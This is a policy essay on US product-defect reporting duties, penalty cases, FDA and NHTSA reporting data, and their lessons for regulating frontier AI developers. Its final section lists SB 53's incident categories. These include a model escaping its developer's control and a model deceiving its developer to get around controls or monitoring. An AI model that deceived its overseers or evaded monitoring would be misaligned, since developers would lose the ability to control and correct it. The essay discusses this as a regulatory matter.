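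A company that reports late cannot safely leave out the dates that show the delay. Under the CPSC's *Prohibited acts and sanctions* (2012), anyone who knowingly and willfully falsifies or conceals a material fact in a report faces criminal penalties. The company must also inform the CPSC "adequately", so even a prompt report can break the law if it has important gaps. An honest report will show how late the company is, but waiting makes the delay longer and leaves customers at risk.

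### Distributors, retailers and companies that stay silent

Distributors and retailers must report as quickly as manufacturers, but their reports can be much shorter. They can phone or write to the CPSC, forward it reportable information they received from another company, or write to the manufacturer or importer about the problem and send the CPSC a copy. They only have to include what they know, and they don't have to file a full report unless staff ask for more. Importers count as manufacturers, so they can't use this easier procedure.

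A retailer that hears about a hazard from the manufacturer must report it too, unless the manufacturer tells the retailer that it has already reported the hazard.

A company need not report if it knows the CPSC is already "adequately informed", but this exception applies only if the agency's staff have received the information that Part 1115 requires, as far as it is reasonably available, or have told the company that they have enough. A news story about the hazard would not normally meet this test, nor would a retailer's assumption that the manufacturer must already have reported. The exception is deliberately narrower than the duty to report, because it requires actual knowledge, while the duty can arise from what a company merely should have known.

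A company can have difficulty finding out whether another has reported, because the CPSC generally can't tell it what others have sent in. The CPSC suggests that the company contact others in its supply chain as part of its investigation, and keep documents showing that one of them has reported. If the company is still unsure, it must report. Some hazards will therefore be reported more than once, but that is a small problem compared with the risk that every company assumes another has reported.

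## What does a late report cost?

A company that reports late breaks the Consumer Product Safety Act even if it later recalls the product and compensates everyone it hurt. The usual consequence is a civil penalty paid to the government, which doesn't require a criminal conviction. Prosecutors can also charge a company that deliberately stayed silent, along with the people who made that decision.

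### How the civil penalty works

The government can seek a civil penalty only if a company violated the Act "knowingly". That word also covers what the company should have known, so a company can face a penalty even if it didn't realize that it had to report, or even that its product was dangerous.

The Act's *Civil penalties* section, as codified in the U.S. Code, sets a maximum of $100,000 for each violation and $15 million for "any related series of violations". The CPSC must adjust both figures for inflation every five years. Its most recent adjustment, *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021), raised them to $120,000 and $17.15 million for violations after January 1, 2022.

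The CPSC was due to publish the next notice by December 1, 2026, but does not appear to have done so by December 5. The notice will apply to violations after January 1, 2027. Consumer prices rose nearly 19% between June 2021 and June 2025, the period the formula seems to use, so the new cap should be about $20 million.

The cap on total penalties matters far more than the amount per violation. When a company fails to report, each unit of the product counts as a separate violation, so the company reaches the current cap with its 143rd unit. Almost any mass-market product sells many more units than that.

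Below the cap, the CPSC has a great deal of discretion, and Congress didn't say how to weigh the factors it must consider. These include how serious the violation was, what was wrong with the product, how severe the risk was, whether anyone was injured, and how many defective units were distributed. The CPSC must also consider the size of the business, including how to avoid undue harm to small businesses, and any other factors it finds appropriate.

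The CPSC often settles these cases. It provisionally accepts an agreement, publishes it and gives the public 15 days to object. Companies often admit nothing when they settle, so the account of Shimano and Daikin below is the government's, and no court has tested it.

### Two civil cases

Companies imported and distributed about 680,000 of the Shimano cranksets in the United States between 2012 and 2023. According to CPSC staff, Shimano made more than 25 individual changes over the nine rounds of redesign to reduce the chance that the parts would separate and break. Riders reported injuries including broken bones.

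Roughly a decade passed between the first warranty claims and the recall, though the staff did not name a date by which Shimano should have reported. In March 2026 Shimano agreed to pay $11.5 million, about $17 per crankset.

The redesigns were probably the most damaging evidence, because they suggest that Shimano's engineers were working on the failure the company had not reported. The law firm Venable (2026) acknowledges that investigating and improving a product before reporting can feel responsible, but warns that "product improvement is not a substitute for regulatory reporting."

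Using redesigns as evidence against companies need not discourage them from fixing faults. A company can avoid having a redesign used against it by reporting when it makes the change, and leaving a known fault in place would expose it to more claims from injured customers. Under a law modelled on section 15(b), an AI developer that retrained a released model after a bad test result without reporting it would be in much the same position as Shimano.

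The Daikin case concerned packaged terminal air conditioners, the self-contained units often found under hotel windows. Between 2017 and 2023, the company received several warranty claims, more than a dozen reports of fires and one report of a smoke inhalation injury. The CPSC alleged that Daikin had enough information to report by December 2019 but delayed for years.

In June 2026 Daikin agreed to pay $8.5 million and appoint an internal compliance monitor. In *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on Daikin's $8.5 Million Civil Penalty*, Feldman (2026) attributed the stricter terms to the seriousness of the allegations, including the long delay, and to Daikin's history of similar violations.

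### When silence is a crime

A violation is criminal only if it is both "knowing and willful". Willfulness generally means the person knew the conduct was unlawful, so carelessness is not enough. The maximum prison sentence is five years. Directors, officers and agents of a company face the same penalties if they knowingly and willfully authorize, order or carry out the violation, whether or not the company is penalized.

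A court can also order the forfeiture of assets associated with the crime. The $17.15 million cap does not apply to criminal fines. Those fall under a general federal law that can base them on the money gained or lost through the crime.

Between 2008 and 2014, Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey company, sold more than 33,000 portable air conditioners whose drain motors could short-circuit and start a fire. In November 2010 the company told the CPSC that it knew of only two fires and had discontinued the product. According to the Justice Department's *New Jersey Company Pleads Guilty and Agrees to Restitution and Civil Penalty*, it knew of at least 16 fires at the time and was still selling the air conditioners.

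In August 2016 a woman died of smoke inhalation after her Royal Sovereign air conditioner caught fire, and her two children were injured. The company did not recall the air conditioners until 2021, more than a decade after it misled the agency.

Royal Sovereign pleaded guilty in August 2025 to willfully failing to report. It also agreed to the maximum civil penalty of $16.025 million, but the government suspended all but $100,000 because the company had little ability to pay. The company had already permanently stopped selling consumer products, and its former chief executive had died in 2023.

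In April 2026 the court imposed a criminal fine of $8 million and ordered the company to pay victims $395,786, according to the Justice Department's *New Jersey Company Sentenced for Failing to Report Dangerously Defective Air Conditioners*. The company could pay so little of its civil penalty that it seems unlikely to pay the fine. Financial penalties have limited effect on a business that has closed, which is one reason to hold individuals liable too.

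The government did that in the Gree case. Simon Chu and Charley Loh were executives and part-owners of the company that imported dehumidifiers Gree made in China into the United States. Evidence at their trial showed that by September 2012 they had received several reports that the dehumidifiers were defective and could catch fire. They also knew about tests showing defects and that they had to report immediately.

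Two executives kept selling Gree dehumidifiers for at least six months without reporting the defect to the CPSC, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. Prosecutors alleged that the executives did not want to pay for a recall. The recall notices eventually linked the dehumidifiers to more than 450 reported fires.

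The consequences arrived over nine years:

- **March 2016.** Three Gree companies agreed to a civil penalty of $15.45 million, then a record. The CPSC had also accused them of misleading its investigators, according to OFW Law's *CPSC Issues Record $15.45 Million Civil Penalty*.
- **October 2021.** The same companies accepted a $91 million criminal resolution. Gree USA agreed to plead guilty, while the other two companies entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if a company meets certain conditions. They also had to compensate fire victims who had not yet received full compensation, as Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First Ever Criminal Prosecution* (2025) notes.
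- **November 2023.** A jury convicted Chu and Loh of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the CPSC. It acquitted them of wire fraud.
- **June 2025.** Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40 months, with fines of $5,000 and $12,000.

No executive had previously gone to prison for failing to report under the Act. Prosecutors had asked for ten years. Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025) describes a dispute over financial loss that helps explain why the sentences were shorter. Federal sentencing guidelines add points, called levels, for the loss a fraud causes, and more levels mean a longer recommended sentence.

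The prosecutors counted as losses the retail price of every dehumidifier sold after the company should have reported, a total of more than $306 million that would have added 28 levels. The defendants argued that the CPSC was the only victim and had lost nothing. Fischer rejected that argument because consumers were victims too. She used the range of $9.5 million to $25 million from the companies' agreement, which added 20 levels, but still called probation "unacceptable".

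The prosecutors' method probably overstates the harm, since many buyers would have got some use from their dehumidifiers. But unlike the civil cap, it has the advantage of making the punishment grow with the sales a company makes while it stays silent.

A defense lawyer complained of a two-tiered justice system because two Americans went to prison while the Chinese parent company received a deferred prosecution, according to Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025). The complaint has some merit, although the companies paid $91 million. Both Americans appealed, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

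Chu and Loh stayed silent for much less time than Daikin allegedly did, but their case was criminal because of what they knew about the fires and the law. At an AI company, messages in which executives discussed both an alarming test result and a reporting deadline could provide the same kind of evidence of knowledge.

The CPSC has since set out how it will decide which cases to refer to prosecutors. Product Safety Letter, a trade publication, lists five considerations: the harm or risk of harm, the role of criminal intent in the offense, what the accused stood to gain, the accused's specialized knowledge, and evidence that the accused knew about the violation.

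Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Signals New Approach to Criminal Regulatory Enforcement* warns that, because of the emphasis on specialized knowledge, businesses with mature compliance departments may face closer scrutiny of what they knew or should have known. Feldman has also suggested that criminal referrals, once rare, might become more common.

### What settlements require besides money

Settlements often require a company to change how it handles safety information. Under its settlement, Shimano must keep written procedures for passing this information to compliance staff, whether or not anyone has reported an injury. It must track warranty claims and other safety complaints, train its employees, and give them a confidential way to raise concerns with a compliance officer or another senior manager. Senior management is responsible for the compliance program, and the board must oversee it.

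Shimano must also audit the program every year and keep the records for at least five years. For three years it must send the CPSC an annual report, sworn under penalty of perjury, that describes the program, the audit results and any failure to comply. Failing to file these reports accurately and on time may be a new violation of the Act.

Most of these requirements are meant to get information from the people who notice a hazard to the people who can report it. They would suit an AI developer quite well, since warnings from its evaluation staff could also fail to reach the people who can report them. A legislator could also require such a program without waiting for a company to break the law.

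The obvious weakness is that the company largely supervises itself. Shimano carries out its own audit, although CPSC staff can ask for records and interview employees. Daikin appoints its own monitor, so the monitor's value will depend on having enough independence and authority to challenge senior managers. Feldman defends monitors by arguing that financial penalties alone sometimes fail to make a company comply in future.

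Repeat offenders support him on that point. The treadmill company Johnson Health Tech had already paid two civil penalties for similar reporting failures before it agreed to pay $16.875 million in August 2026 (Feldman, 2026, *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*). This time the settlement also provides for compliance monitoring. The two repeat offenders show that a company can pay a penalty and then allegedly do much the same thing again. They don't show that penalties generally fail, since companies that reformed after a first penalty would not appear in later cases.

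### Do the penalties follow a consistent method?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the penalties has come from the CPSC's own commissioners. In the Daikin statement, Feldman wrote that until recently the program "lacked clear guiding principles" and that similar cases had drawn very different penalties with little explanation. He argued that this weakened deterrence and left companies unsure what the agency expected.

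Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$15.8 Million Penalty for Product Safety Violation Highlights Disagreements Within CPSC* reports that a commissioner had made a similar complaint about an earlier $15.8 million settlement. He voted for the settlement but objected that the agency had no consistent way of calculating penalties, noting that the company was paying nearly the maximum even though nobody had died.

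When announcing the Shimano settlement, Feldman proposed that similar violations should lead to comparable penalties and the most egregious to the largest, according to Arnold & Porter's *Shimano, Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc. Agree to Settle CPSC* (2026). He later added that repeat offenders should expect greater consequences than first-time violators.

The 2026 penalties fit these principles only loosely. Johnson, with two earlier penalties and at least 71 reports of injuries, paid the most. But Daikin, which was also a repeat offender and whose products had allegedly caught fire, paid $3 million less than Shimano.

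The difference may have a good explanation, since the CPSC described far fewer incidents at Daikin and the monitor is itself a consequence. But Feldman justified the Daikin penalty in general terms, without a calculation that outsiders could check, so it is hard to tell whether the difference is principled or arbitrary.

A published formula would also have a drawback, because a company that could predict its penalty exactly might decide that silence was worth the price. The CPSC could reduce this risk by publishing, after setting each penalty, how much each factor raised or lowered it, without committing to a fixed tariff. An AI regulator would need this kind of explanation even more, because it would have few past cases to compare with a new one.

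### Is the cap high enough to deter a large company?

Without the cap, the maximum penalties would be absurdly large. The table multiplies the number of units by the current limit of $120,000, although some of the sales were made when the limit was lower. The charges against Clorox covered at least 37 million bottles of cleaner. The company agreed in January 2026 to pay $14.15 million, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026). The last row assumes that the invented folding-stool company paid the full cap.

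| Product | Units | Maximum without the cap | Penalty | Penalty per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clorox cleaner | 37 million | $4.44 trillion | $14.15 million | $0.38 |
| Shimano cranksets | 680,000 | $81.6 billion | $11.5 million | $16.91 |
| Folding stools | 40,000 | $4.8 billion | $17.15 million | $428.75 |

Some limit on penalties makes sense, since no court would order Clorox to pay trillions of dollars over contaminated cleaner. But with a fixed limit, the maximum penalty per unit falls as a company sells more units. A $17.15 million penalty would probably bankrupt the stool company, while a big manufacturer could pay less than a dollar per unit and stay in business.

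For the leading AI companies, the whole cap would equal only a few hours of revenue. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, a realistic order of magnitude for the largest ones in 2026, takes in about $5.7 million an hour, so the cap would equal three hours of its revenue. At $20 billion a year it would equal seven and a half hours, and at $100 billion an hour and a half.

Revenue is only a rough guide to deterrence, which depends on how the penalty compares with the benefit of staying silent. Suppose that reporting a bad test result would delay a new model by one week, and that the model would add 5% to the company's $50 billion annual revenue. The delay would cost the company about $48 million in revenue, nearly three times the penalty cap. Staying silent would be more profitable even if the company were certain to be caught. With a one in four chance of being caught, it would face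 an expected penalty of only $4.3 million.

This calculation leaves out risks such as lawsuits, lost customers and prison. It also assumes that a report would delay the launch, although filing a section 15(b) report does not by itself stop a company from selling its product. Still, it suggests that a fixed cap of this size would add little to a large AI developer's existing reasons to be honest.

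Some members of Congress think the cap is too low even for ordinary products. In August 2026, Senator Peter Welch and four colleagues introduced the *Consumer Advocacy and Protection Act of 2026*. It would remove the cap on penalties for a related series of violations, raise the limit for each violation to $250,000, and adjust that limit for inflation every year.

Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Kevin Mullin introduced a House version on November 20. Schakowsky argued that the current limits let big corporations "skirt real accountability" (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection, Hold Mega-Corporations Accountable*, 2026).

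The cap is probably holding down at least some penalties, since many cluster just below it. Johnson's was 98% of the maximum, and Beveridge & Diamond's *CPSC Compliance* counts at least five penalties above $15 million since 2023 for failing to report immediately.

But removing the cap would leave the CPSC's discretion almost unchecked. Under the bill, the theoretical maximum for Shimano would be $170 billion, which is no guide to what Shimano ought to pay. The agency would choose penalties from a far wider range using the same unweighted list of factors, and a company with a reasonable defense might settle out of fear of what a court could order. For AI developers, a cap set as a percentage of revenue would be better, since it would matter to the largest companies without threatening to ruin small ones.

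## Do companies report on time?

Nobody knows how often companies report consumer product defects on time. Penalty cases reveal only the delays that the CPSC caught and chose to pursue, and nobody counts the hazards that companies never reported. Researchers have better figures for medical devices, where about one in six reports with usable dates arrived late. A federal order that requires companies to report crashes involving driving software is also useful evidence, because it already covers a form of AI.

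### Why penalties don't measure compliance

To measure how often companies report late, a researcher would need to know when each company had reportable information, when it told the regulator, and how many hazards it never reported. The CPSC knows when each report arrived. But the date a report was due depends on the company's own files, and the company and the CPSC may disagree about it, as they did in the Clorox case. The number of unreported hazards is unknown almost by definition.

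Suppose companies in each of two industries discover 1,000 reportable hazards in a year. In the first, they report 200 late, and the regulator catches one in 20 of those. In the second, they report 20 late, and the regulator catches half. Both industries get ten penalties, although late reporting is ten times as common in the first.

Penalty cases also give a misleading picture of the typical delay. The companies in the cases described earlier allegedly waited for months or years. The CPSC would be less likely to spend its lawyers' time on a company that was three weeks late, so short delays could be common without leading to many penalties.

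### Consumer products

The CPSC received more than 681,000 reports of harm in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from about 509,000 the year before, according to its *Agency Financial Report* (2026). That total doesn't separate companies' reports from everyone else's, so we can't use it to work out how many section 15(b) reports the agency received or how many were late. The increase could reflect more injuries, easier reporting or a change in what the agency counts.

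In 1978, GAO found that the CPSC had "no assurance" that companies were reporting defects. That finding is too old to be good evidence of how companies behave today, but the CPSC still can't easily tell a company with no hazards from one that is hiding a hazard.

The share of recalls that lead to a penalty is another rough indicator. The CPSC announces several hundred recalls a year. Clorox, Shimano, Daikin and Johnson agreed to civil penalties in the 2026 fiscal year, and even if a few other companies did too, the share is probably only one or two percent. This comparison is crude because a penalty often comes years after the recall. A low share could also mean either that nearly all companies reported promptly or that the CPSC rarely looked closely.

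The trend in penalties doesn't show whether companies report on time either. *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO* (Greene, Marquez and Ward, 2026), written by three lawyers who advise companies on product safety, reports that the number of civil penalty settlements fell over the past decade. The median penalty rose from roughly $7.2 million in 2015–2020 to more than $9.3 million in 2020–2025, though some of that rise is inflation. Fewer settlements might mean that companies report more promptly, but the CPSC says the number of cases varies from year to year with the "priorities of the Commission", so the count reflects the agency's choices at least as much as companies' behavior.

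The CPSC measures its own speed. In fiscal year 2025, staff reached a preliminary view of the hazard within 85 business days in nearly 91% of priority A, B and C cases. This figure excludes Fast Track cases, in which a company offers a quick recall and staff skip the preliminary view. The agency accepted a remedy or warned the public within 90 days of reaching a preliminary view in 97.4% of cases.

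A case that only just met both limits would take about seven months. Reporting three days late therefore adds very little to the time customers spend at risk, but a two-year delay accounts for most of that time.

The agency could also measure how quickly companies report, because every full report should include a dated chronology. Even the median time from the first complaint to the report would be informative, although the first complaint often arrives before the company has a duty to report.

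### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also give the date they learned of the event, so anyone with the data can compare it with the date the FDA received the report.

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. The reports concerned about 13,600 deaths, 1.6 million injuries and 2.9 million malfunctions. The results below come from a summary by the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, titled *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

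| Time from the manufacturer's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports are known to have missed the deadline, which is 16% of those with usable dates. BMJ Group announced that over 1.2 million had missed it, but that count includes reports without usable dates, some of which were presumably on time. Late reports made up 13.5% of the total if every undated report was on time, and 29% if every one was late.

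Two thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Even a six-month limit would have left about 400,000 reports late, so a tight deadline was probably not the main cause of the delays.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. This suggests a serious failure at a few companies more than general carelessness, although the study could not determine why manufacturers were late. The concentration is encouraging for a regulator with few staff, because fixing the procedures of three companies might have prevented some 300,000 late reports.

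Manufacturers seem to have been quicker to report deaths than injuries or malfunctions. At least 7.4% of reports about deaths were late, compared with 12.8% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions. The true shares may be higher, because some of the undated reports were probably late too. But manufacturers were slower with riskier devices. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class. Infusion pumps and glucose monitors, which patients depend on every day, were among the devices with many late reports.

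The study's main weakness is that manufacturers supplied the dates. A company could make a late report look on time by recording a later date of notice. The data also excluded events that manufacturers never reported. The true share of events that manufacturers fail to report on time is therefore more likely to be above 16% than below it.

Makers of consumer products might do better or worse than device makers. Their deadline is much shorter, and they have to decide whether their information is reportable, which is harder than noticing that a patient has died. But device makers file thousands of reports, so one faulty procedure can make a very large number of them late. The FDA's figures can't be applied directly to makers of toys and bicycles, but they make it hard to assume that companies comply just because a deadline is clear.

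### Crashes involving driving software

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving systems. The driver assistance systems covered by the order, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control the car's speed while a human watches the road. Automated driving systems, such as those in driverless taxis, do all the driving in at least some conditions.

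The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads in the United States if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The deadline depends on what happened:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to the hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
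| A truck towed a vehicle away | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

These triggers require much less judgment than section 15(b). A company doesn't have to decide whether the software was defective, or even whether it caused the crash. The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives any information about a crash, including an unproven allegation in a lawsuit, so it gets no extra time to investigate first. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and that its broad definition of a crash limits the need for "subjective judgment calls".

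The order treats driving software as vehicle equipment and covers prototypes on public roads, so it avoids two of the gaps in the Consumer Product Safety Act.

But the order requires only what section 1 called harm reports. If a driverless car swerves into oncoming traffic and everyone avoids a crash, the company doesn't have to report it. NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. A separate law still requires manufacturers to report safety defects, but that duty again depends on a company's judgment about its own product.

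Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, which is eight times the CPSC's cap. A single crash report filed six months late could in theory lead to a $5 million fine, whereas the CPSC's maximum doesn't grow with the delay.

### What changed in 2025

The 2025 amendment relaxed the order. Companies previously had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. They also had to send an update on the tenth day. They now have five days to report and must send updates only if they learn something materially new.

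The amendment also ended the requirement to file a report every month even if there were no crashes. That reduces paperwork but makes it harder to tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or failed to report them. If a company falsely reports that it had no crashes, NHTSA can show that the report was untrue, but if the company files nothing, NHTSA first has to find out that there was a crash to report.

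NHTSA expects the new version to take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. It expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking roughly two hours. That averages about 175 hours for each of the roughly 110 companies covered, or around a month of one person's work. A report on a worrying AI evaluation would surely take longer than two hours to write. Still, judging by this estimate, companies can meet a reporting duty in little time if they can easily tell when it applies.

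Carmakers asked for five business days to report instead of five calendar days, and NHTSA refused. The agency plans to make the three-year order a permanent regulation.

### Cruise and the incomplete report

A company can report on time and still mislead a regulator. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left the dragging out of both that report and its ten-day update.

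Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty in a September 2024 settlement with NHTSA. Two months later it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

The dragging was the most important fact for a safety regulator. Another driver caused the first collision, but the software alone caused the car to move off with a person under it. A study that only compared dates, like Everhart and colleagues' study of medical devices, would have classed Cruise's report as compliant. Rates of late reporting therefore understate how often regulators fail to get the information they need.

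### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because some of its crash reports had arrived "several months or more" after the crashes, according to Claims Journal (2025). Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The following month, NHTSA listed 123 reports with possible delays and asked Tesla to explain each one (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

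The deadline runs from the day the company has notice of a crash, so a long gap between a crash and a report doesn't prove that Tesla broke the order. If a damaged car never sent its data, Tesla might not have known about the crash. NHTSA therefore began by asking when Tesla first received notice of each crash.

Tesla may have had some of the information all along. In its revised request of October 2025, NHTSA wrote that it understood that certain data sources had failed to identify crashes as intended, and that Tesla had since begun reviewing the older data. NHTSA could argue that a company has received information once it is on the company's servers, even if nobody has read it. The same argument could apply to an AI developer that keeps complete logs of its tests but reads only a fraction of them.

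NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company had reportedly blamed on a drunk driver. Under the order, Tesla's duty to report depends on whether it had information, or even just an allegation, that driver assistance was on, so the driver's condition would not excuse it from reporting.

In September, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every reportable crash that it had learned about from customers but not reported. In the October version of the request, NHTSA asked instead how Tesla handles customer complaints about crashes. An answer to the September question would have come much closer to a count of the missing reports, which nobody has for consumer products either.

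Checking a large company's reports also takes a long time. In January 2026, during a separate inquiry into traffic violations by its cars, Tesla told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could review about 300 a day. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla complained that answering several inquiries at once, including the one about late reports, was "unduly burdensome" and made its answers worse. NHTSA gave Tesla five more weeks. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have announced a result in the late-reporting inquiry.

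### How good is the crash data?

NHTSA publishes the data on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, where it warns that some crashes go unreported because the manufacturer doesn't hear about them. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and many of these cars can't send detailed crash data to the manufacturer. Companies have sometimes confused driver assistance with automated driving in their reports, and the same crash can appear more than once.

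Companies also don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. A company that collects good data may look more dangerous than one that knows little about its cars.

Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla files roughly 85% of all driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert, a journalist who criticizes Tesla's secrecy, accepts that this is not necessarily a bad sign, because Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with these systems than other companies' customers do.

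Yet Tesla, which files most of the reports, may also be failing to report some crashes. In March 2026, in another investigation into how Tesla's software performs in poor visibility, NHTSA noted that limits in the company's data and labeling could have led to under-reporting.

The public sees even less than NHTSA does. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work, and the written account of the crash. Tesla withholds the written account in 99.9% of its reports, by Lambert's count, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Lambert works around this by matching the remaining details, such as the city, month, vehicle and time, with local news stories about fatal crashes.

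Some commenters on the order wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA replied that verification would delay the reports and that the agency already compares them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. This reply is reasonable for car crashes, which usually happen in public and often involve people with no reason to protect the manufacturer.

### Can the CPSC check?

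Greene and colleagues write that the CPSC intends to review every recall for a possible failure to report on time, including Fast Track recalls, which it used to review less closely. If the agency published the results, they would give an approximate rate of late reporting for recalled products, but they would not cover hazards that never led to a recall.

The CPSC may not have enough people to do this well. Annual recalls rose by nearly 93% between 2021 and 2025, and warnings it issued without the company's agreement rose by more than 700%. Meanwhile, the agency has been planning for a smaller staff. A serious review of one recall could involve years of complaints and engineering records, as the Shimano case did.

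President Trump also removed three of the agency's commissioners. They sued, and a federal judge briefly reinstated them, but an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2026, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026).

The judge closed the fired CPSC commissioners' case on November 30, citing the appeals court and a June Supreme Court ruling that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026)). Future commissioners will know that they could lose their jobs over a decision the White House dislikes, which could make them reluctant to penalize a politically powerful company.

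Feldman was the only commissioner for about a year, until Karen Sessions joined on August 19, 2026. Brien Lorenze followed on September 8, which gave the CPSC a quorum again (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). Feldman still leads the agency as acting chairman, and two of the five seats are empty.

Penalties don't show a collapse in enforcement, and the CPSC can clearly still negotiate large settlements. It collected $13.3 million in civil penalties and fines in fiscal year 2025, less than the maximum for a single company. The next fiscal year, with Feldman as the only commissioner for most of it, Clorox, Shimano, Daikin and Johnson agreed to pay about $51 million in total.

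However, those four cases concern delays that began years ago, and staff may have done much of the work before the cuts. If the CPSC has become worse at spotting new cases, the effect on penalties might not appear until around 2030.

Former employees of the CPSC fear that it is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*. But the agency announced in October 2026 that its inspector general had credited Feldman's leadership with progress on longstanding management problems.

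The same inspector general had been more critical in January. In a letter published with the CPSC's accounts, he wrote that poor communication "continues to plague" the agency, and auditors found two serious weaknesses in its financial controls. These findings concern bookkeeping, so they don't show that the CPSC investigates hazards badly. They are still a little awkward for an agency that penalizes companies when information doesn't pass between their offices.

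The Justice Department, which brings the criminal cases, has also reorganized. It dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch in late 2025 and created a new enforcement branch. Greene and colleagues don't expect this to slow enforcement, but they say the practical effect is uncertain.

### How much does the duty depend on checking?

A reporting duty probably produces a good deal of information even under a weak regulator. The FDA received 71% of device reports on time in a period when it also received some 600,000 late ones, so most companies evidently comply without waiting for a penalty. Reporting becomes a routine task, and the people who do it generally have no reason to break the law.

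Regulators most need to check the reports that companies are reluctant to file. Cruise sent its report promptly but left out the worst fact. Royal Sovereign told the CPSC about two fires when it knew of at least 16. A regulator that only collected reports would have learned of both problems but underestimated the danger.

Regulators usually discover omissions like these because the harm leaves evidence outside the company. NHTSA could ask Tesla about the crash that killed four people because a newspaper had covered it. The CPSC hears from injured customers and can read their lawsuits. If an AI developer finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, the only evidence may be a log on its own servers.

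A duty for AI developers would therefore depend more on checks by the regulator than the duties for toys, pacemakers and cars do. The regulator would need the right to inspect test records and the expertise to understand them, and employees willing to come forward would help. A simple first step would be to copy the FDA and require developers to state on every report when they first learned of the problem.

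The regulator would have one large advantage over the CPSC because there are so few frontier developers that even a small agency could examine them all each year.

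## What must AI developers report today?

Congress has not passed a law that requires frontier developers to report dangerous test results, so the existing US duties come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Unlike section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, all three can cover a model that its developer has never released. But they mostly require a report only after someone has been hurt, whereas section 15(b) requires one once a company's information points to a hazard.

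### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both must report a "critical safety incident", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as any of four events:

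- **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
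- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

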